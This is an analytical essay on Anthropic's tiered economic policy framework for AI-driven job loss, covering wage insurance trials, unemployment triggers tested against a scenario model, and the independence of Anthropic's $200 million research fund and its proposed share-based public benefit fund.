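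In a randomized trial in five cities, Canada offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost pay for two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* reports that the offer raised full-time re-employment in that period by 4.4 percentage points, though only two in ten people with the offer ever received a payment. Fifteen months after random assignment, people with the offer earned 4.6 percent less on average than the control group, perhaps because some had taken worse jobs.

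Germany introduced its scheme in 2003 for workers aged 50 or over. *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte*, by Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues, explains that the scheme paid part of the difference in wages for as long as the worker could otherwise have drawn unemployment benefits. Evaluators found minimal effects. Lack of awareness was only part of the problem. In *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016) sent brochures to randomly chosen men. Awareness rose by 20 percentage points, but Hyman and colleagues report that few more people signed up.

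These results conflict less than they seem to. To qualify, Canadians had to find full-time work quickly and Germans had to apply before starting the new job, so both studies are better evidence about schemes that few people use than about wage insurance itself. I expect a simple American version to do better.

The American study also has limits, since it covers a small program and people who lost their jobs at about age 50. Hyman and colleagues warn that the program's savings for the government could change if it covered far more people. Subsidized workers might then take jobs that others would have filled.

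### Longer benefits and slower layoffs

At about 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic's priority becomes unemployment insurance, which most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 the Extended Benefits program has added weeks in states with high unemployment, but the extra weeks can start late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. The current trigger generally requires unemployment to be higher than in previous years, so if unemployment rises and stays high, a particular concern with AI, the extra weeks can end while work is still scarce.

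Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, estimated that benefit extensions during the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Their study addresses the usual objection to longer benefits, that they discourage people from looking for work. Some states had extended benefits only because early official figures overstated their unemployment, which let the researchers separate the effect of the benefits from the effect of a bad economy. Anthropic's pandemic evidence, from Peter Ganong and colleagues, is weaker support for longer benefits because it mostly concerns larger weekly payments. Both studies also cover slumps that ended, and extra time to search helps less if the jobs don't come back.

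Anthropic would add monthly payments for people who have exhausted their benefits and for new entrants who can't find a first job after a documented search. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, which new entrants lack.

The most contested step in Tier 2 is Anthropic's support for "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement". The company argues that the rules must apply uniformly, because a firm that slows down alone loses the market to firms that don't. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims clerks at $60,000 a year, and AI could do half the work. An insurer that dismisses 50 clerks at once saves $3 million a year, before paying for the AI, and can undercut its competitor. If the law makes both insurers spread the cuts over three years, neither can undercut the other by dismissing clerks sooner.

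The argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't say what the rules would require or make clear whether they would cover AI companies, their customers or both. The rules might cap layoffs, lengthen notice periods or charge firms for each dismissal. Officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, which would also be a problem for adjustment assistance. A firm could still shrink by not replacing people who leave, and American rules wouldn't bind a foreign competitor. Windfall Trust read the passage as conditional support for slowing AI *development*, but Anthropic writes only about AI's rollout and worker displacement.

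### When unemployment passes every peak

In Tier 3, income support would last for years. Unemployment benefits usually depend on past pay, but Anthropic would gradually move them toward a common floor, so a former lawyer and a former cashier could eventually receive the same payment. The company thinks paying people in proportion to their old wages gets harder to justify as the years pass, and a common floor could lead into a basic income.

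For the larger changes, Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies. It lists options to study, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. The revenue could fund a basic income, public wealth funds or much larger capital accounts. Anthropic also expects some earlier measures to be phased out at this point, because tying income to employment could do harm if demand for workers falls sharply and stays low.

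Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is somewhat firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He writes that long-term income support for much of the workforce will likely be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He argues that governments have had to weigh redistribution against growth because growth was hard to achieve, but that with powerful AI the difficulty might instead lie in sharing the growth. He also calls for better measurement and for incentives such as wage insurance and retention credits, whose inefficiency he would readily accept because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset it. He doesn't specify levels of unemployment that should trigger these policies, and he thinks policy can only give society time to work out where people will find purpose.

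### What moved after October 2025

The framework differs from the October 2025 survey in three ways. Anthropic moved taxes on compute and tokens from the moderate scenario to the most severe tier. It had placed public stakes in AI companies in the fast-moving scenario, and now keeps wealth funds in Tier 3 but moves AI shares in personal accounts to Tier 1. The framework also omits faster permits for data centers, which the company had said it consistently advocated.

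Delaying AI taxes suits Anthropic, which would pay them or pass them on. There is also a reasonable case for waiting, since a government has less need of a new tax base while most people still earn wages. But the October paper also suggested taxing automation to offset the harm to displaced workers, and a tax meant to slow displacement has to take effect before most of it happens. McCrory argued for such a tax at Harvard three months after the framework came out. Anthropic hasn't explained how his argument fits with leaving AI taxes until Tier 3.

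### Testing the triggers

The model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September 2026, can be used to check whether unemployment is a good trigger. It represents the economy as a set of tasks and splits workers into two groups. The cognitive group, about 62 percent of employment, covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the model, AI affects only this group's tasks.

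Each scenario sets the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use. Multiplying these three numbers by labor's 60 percent share of income gives the approximate rise in overall productivity. In the substantial case that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because firms also add capital.

When AI takes over a task, the wages for it become income for the owners of capital. When AI assists a worker, the worker keeps the task. Displaced workers look for jobs mainly outside cognitive work. Unemployment rises because cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed and because changing occupations is hard. In the extreme case, a displaced office worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is 4 percent as effective as a search within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

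| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
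| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme case, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, above Tier 2's 10 percent level. Whether that puts it in Tier 3 depends on what counts as a historical peak, which Anthropic doesn't define. Annual unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis but at about 25 percent in the Great Depression. If the Depression is the standard, the extreme case is still in Tier 2, and the government would extend unemployment insurance in an economy that already looks like Tier 3. Output would be a third larger than without AI, while workers' total income would be almost unchanged. Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully replacing cognitive workers' lost income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

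A deeper problem with the trigger is that unemployment depends on how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the economists' extreme case, fully flexible wages lead to only 3.1 percent unemployment, but cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than without AI. With very rigid wages, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent and cognitive wages are slightly higher. The same advance in AI could therefore leave unemployment below Tier 1's 5 percent or well above Tier 2's 10 percent, depending on whether employers cut pay or staff.

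Anthropic rightly recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them and doesn't say what to do when they point in a different direction from the unemployment rate. A threshold for the labor share would have to specify how the share is measured. The model starts from a labor share of 60 percent, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. A 55 percent trigger would already have been met on the measure Axios reports, but the model's labor share would have to fall five points from its starting level to reach it.

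The model is a rough test. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, notes that it leaves out policy responses, business cycles and possible shortfalls in demand. If laid-off workers spend less and other firms then cut jobs, as Nolan describes, unemployment could be higher than in the table. It could also be lower, because the model assumes every displaced worker keeps looking for a job, while in reality some would stop looking and no longer count as unemployed. Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme case more of a thought experiment.

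### The labor market now

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 or over with at least a bachelor's degree, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. By Anthropic's main trigger, the United States is in Tier 1 or slightly better.

Less encouragingly, the participation rate, or the share of people working or looking for work, fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the year, and slightly fewer people had jobs. If participation had held steady with the same number of people employed, unemployment would be about 5 percent. Retirement and other causes unrelated to AI can lower participation, so the drop isn't evidence that AI is displacing workers, but it shows that the unemployment rate can fall without more people working. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise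 November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) noted that employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November and that economists found the jobs report confusing.

The clearest warning concerns young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Anthropic cites this study and a 2026 paper by its own economists, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, as evidence that employment growth is weaker for entry-level workers in exposed jobs.

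Other 2026 data point the other way. Windfall Trust describes a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs in which heavy adopters of AI increased their early-career staff by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms. Both findings could be true, since adopters may be taking business from competitors that then hire less, or growing firms may buy more AI.

Some economists expect the effects to stay small. The modest scenario's 1.6 percent gain in GDP is only slightly above an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and similar to figures from the OECD. In the model's terms, economists disagree about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. Even Acemoglu joined nearly 200 economists and technology leaders in a 2026 letter warning of risks including job displacement. Current data can't resolve the disagreement, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start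 from the same readings in mid-2026 and barely differ until after 2027.

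## Where does the money go, and can the research be independent?

A government that waits to see which of the economists' scenarios comes true will have little time to find out which remedies work. Anthropic wants its grants to pay for research that tests remedies in advance.

The results of the early awards are hard to judge because Anthropic's page for them, now closed to applications, names no recipients or papers, although most of the first projects should have finished long ago. According to Albergotti, an in-house team of economists was to choose the winners. BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom, Anthropic launches program to track AI's economic fallout* quotes Sarah Heck of Anthropic as saying at the launch that the work "doesn't necessarily have to be peer-reviewed". Not requiring peer review was reasonable for a six-month project, but it makes a public list of results more important,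 because readers can't rely on a journal to have checked the work.

Anthropic has since stopped giving small grants. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the company found it hard "to scale capacity to manage many small grants at once" and expects large projects to have more impact. The early awards suited a doctoral student with a good dataset, but the new fund accepts proposals only from universities, research institutes and nonprofits experienced in large field experiments. Anthropic is open to partners who would run a set of small pilots themselves, which could allow some smaller projects to take part.

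### A few very large projects

Anthropic announced the fund in June with few details and an "initial" $200 million, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). The agenda followed in July. Most projects should cost $5 million to $30 million, and Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million. The $200 million would therefore fund about 7 projects at $30 million each or 40 at $5 million each. The $1 million minimum for direct funding is 20 times the largest early award.

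The five priorities follow the Economic Policy Framework closely:

| Priority | A study the fund invites |
|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Give some teams AI tools they helped design and others tools chosen by managers |
| Moving between jobs | Test apprenticeships for fields where AI does the junior work |
| Income support | Extend unemployment benefits when an industry or occupation declines |
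| Worker stakes in AI | Pay residents near a data center a share of its returns |
| Public investment | Offer displaced workers guaranteed jobs in public service |

The fund is open to projects worldwide, though Anthropic admits that its suggestions lean toward the United States. Anthropic is also willing to fund pilots that are not randomized trials, arguing that the best solutions may be ones nobody has tried.

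### Three experiments and their limits

The most unusual suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training and job-placement programs. Small programs often depend on a few good instructors and committed employers, and a drill could test whether they still work when many more people enroll. It could also test whether trained workers take jobs that other applicants would have gotten. If randomly chosen counties expanded their programs a year before the rest, researchers could compare employment across whole counties as well as among trainees.

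Money limits the size of the drill, though. At the $10,000 per trainee that American Compass proposed for its training grant, $30 million would train 3,000 people and leave nothing for the research. That would hardly strain a large state's training system, so the drill needs a small state or a government willing to share the cost. Other employers would also be hiring during the drill, but they might not be in a real emergency.

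The second design is a long pilot of unconditional income at "livable levels". Researchers would track family stability, child development, civic life and how people spend their time, as well as employment. A pilot that paid $2,000 a month for five years, for example, would cost $120,000 per participant, so $30 million would cover 250 people before staff costs. With 500 more people in a control group, about 60 percent of whom work, the study could reliably detect a change in employment of roughly 11 percentage points. It would probably miss a change of 5 points, which would matter a great deal in a national program.

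A pilot like this is better at showing how a secure income changes a person's life than how it would change a society without enough work. Participants know the payments will end, and most of their neighbors still have jobs. Paying everyone in one town would come closer to the future Anthropic has in mind, but at the same rate, this would cost $120 million a year in a town with 5,000 adults.

Trials of capital accounts would be cheaper per person. A $20 million project could put $5,000 into each of 4,000 accounts, let half the holders withdraw freely and restrict the other half to spending on training, moving or a credential. Researchers could then see how quickly people drain the accounts and whether those who lose a job use the money to find a better one. Few holders would lose a job during the trial, so researchers would learn more by recruiting people in occupations that are already shrinking.

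No such trial can show whether the accounts would protect people if AI made capital far more valuable, because all the participants face the same stock market and a few years of returns are a poor guide to the next twenty. Randomization is a good way to choose the rules of the accounts, but the expectation that they would protect people still rests on economic theory.

Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page lists the five priorities but no grantees, and the company appears to have announced no grants as of early December 2026. A five-year income pilot that began in 2027 would not end until 2032. Anthropic wants researchers to share what they learn publicly at key milestones because early findings may be more useful than complete results that come too late.

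### Fellows and shares

Separately from the research fund, Anthropic has committed $150 million to a related program, Claude Corps, which is to place 1,000 fellows with nonprofits at an average cost of $150,000 per fellow.

The other, an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, could become far larger. In October 2026 the company proposed to put 5 percent of its shares into the fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money might go to traditional nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", for example to help with labor market disruption. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

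The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) cites an expected valuation of at least $1.5 trillion when Anthropic lists on the stock market. At that price, a 5 percent stake would be worth $75 billion, 375 times the research fund. Selling 4 percent of the stake each year would raise about $3 billion, as much as Amodei's 3 percent tax. Dividing the full $75 billion once among 260 million American adults would give each about $288. The stake could therefore pay for serious experiments and substantial adjustment assistance, but not for a lasting basic income.

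EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, as of late October, stockholders had not yet approved the plan and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Stockholders do not appear to have approved it since. EconoTimes also reports Anthropic's estimate that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public benefit.

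The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as a new entity within the company. Anthropic chose this over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving. But American law requires a charity to use its assets for charitable purposes and file public accounts, while a company's subsidiary is generally controlled by its owner. The fund partly addresses Windfall Trust's complaint about shares, though the public would own nothing directly and Anthropic would decide who benefits.

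### Who gets to set the questions

Critics of the research money point to cuts in public funding. Political scientist Henry Farrell made this case in *The New York Times* with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, and summarizes it in *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026). They argue that the Trump administration is eliminating National Science Foundation support for economics, political science and sociology just as OpenAI and Anthropic offer social scientists enormous sums. They accept that some people in the labs care about the public interest, but think the labs are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell goes further and suspects that some of the money is meant to make an unpopular technology easier to accept. Matias (2026) shared the *Times* article's warning that a world with only industry funding "will skew public debate".

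The usual reply is that social science needs the money. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor calls the field "funding-starved" in the subtitle of *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), and asks what it would give up by accepting Anthropic's $200 million. The shortage is a good reason to take the grant, but it also gives the funder more influence. A department with only one possible sponsor can't reject bad terms as easily as a department with five, so it will probably study what that sponsor wants studied.

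Anthropic could influence policy through its choice of which studies to fund, even if every result is accurate. Suppose it pays for 20 excellent trials of training, income support and investment accounts, and nobody pays for a study of slower adoption. A legislator choosing between the two approaches would have 20 trials of the first and only arguments about the second.

Anthropic's agenda partly bears this out. All five priorities take the spread of AI as given and focus on how people can adapt to it or share in the gains. None of the suggested studies would test legal limits on how fast firms may replace staff, although the framework supports rules that manage the pace of displacement. But the agenda does invite experiments that give workers a say in how their employer uses AI, as well as comparisons of taxes on compute and automation. It also welcomes proposals outside the five priorities,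 and the first list of grants will show how many of these Anthropic funds.

It counts in Anthropic's favor that some of these taxes would cost it revenue, since a purely self-serving funder would leave them off the list. But inviting the research poses little immediate risk to that revenue, because the framework puts off new taxes until unemployment passes historical peaks. The findings could also help Anthropic. If researchers found that customers bear most of a token tax, opponents of the tax would quote them.

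The conflict of interest also varies between projects. Anthropic has little stake in whether a guaranteed income improves children's health. It has a much larger stake in whether AI tools make junior staff more skilled or easier to dismiss, especially if the tool being tested is Claude. Experiments on that question may also need data that only the AI company holds and outside researchers can't reproduce. Access to those data is the best reason for researchers to work with Anthropic, but also the easiest way for Anthropic to influence their work.

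### Motive and timing

Anthropic announced the research fund four months before it filed for a stock market listing, and the Public Benefit Fund in the same month as the filing. Donations at such a time are good publicity, but the dates are weak evidence of motive because Windfall Trust had asked for a gift of shares at the listing. Anthropic was also under political pressure. On the day Anthropic announced the research fund, President Trump told reporters that AI companies would discuss "giving back" to the public. Two days earlier, OpenAI had set out its own goals for sharing AI's gains, as Huamani noted.

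The stronger objection, which applies even if Anthropic's motives are excellent, is that the people affected have no vote when a company's board decides which populations receive money. The Roosevelt Institute asked four policy experts what single change would most improve Anthropic's accountability and help the public share in its gains, and offered Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public equity stakes as one example. Under a tax or a public stake, voters could remove the legislators who control the money. A voluntary fund can start sooner and doesn't prevent Congress from acting, but Congress may feel less need to act.

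### Who selects, who publishes

The independence of grant-funded research depends mainly on who picks the projects, who controls the data and who can delay publication. The July agenda doesn't name the people who will pick the projects, and it refers applicants to a separate request for proposals. Its request for public findings at key milestones is a good sign, because a company can't easily suppress a study whose early results are already public. This safeguard would be stronger if Anthropic also publicly promised that researchers may publish their final results without its consent.

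OpenAI asks for more control in a comparable program. Its *Economic research exchange request for proposals* requires researchers to share intermediate findings with the company's economics team and to coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path". That review would be harmless if it only removed customers' private data, but not if it let the company delay an unwelcome result.

Anthropic has also hired Anton Korinek, who had served on its outside advisory council, as an economist. His move is part of a wider trend. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, and that some observers worry corporate backing can distort research.

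Anyone can check the mathematics in Korinek's earlier arguments, and his move doesn't refute them. It does mean that the scenario model he wrote with colleagues is company research, however good it is. Anthropic had outside economists review that model and disclosed some of their doubts, which is more than many companies do. But reviewers of a finished model have no say in what the company studies next, and an adviser who might later want a job there has a reason to soften criticism.

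Other funders have found ways to reduce these problems. The nonprofit Equitable Growth names the five members of its advisory committee, including Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman, in its call for research proposals, *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (2024), so applicants can judge their leanings. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) wants researchers to be more open about conflicts from industry funding, and preferably to do work that doesn't depend on it. Leading medical journals expect researchers to register a trial and its main outcomes before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to drop a disappointing result later.

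Disclosure and registration protect individual studies, but they don't change who sets the agenda. Anthropic could change that by having an outside organization manage the $200 million, as happened with an earlier fund it supported. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, and the Meridian Institute, an outside organization, managed it at first, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An outside manager might be slower and might reject projects Anthropic likes, but it could also fund the study of slower adoption that the company's own agenda leaves out.
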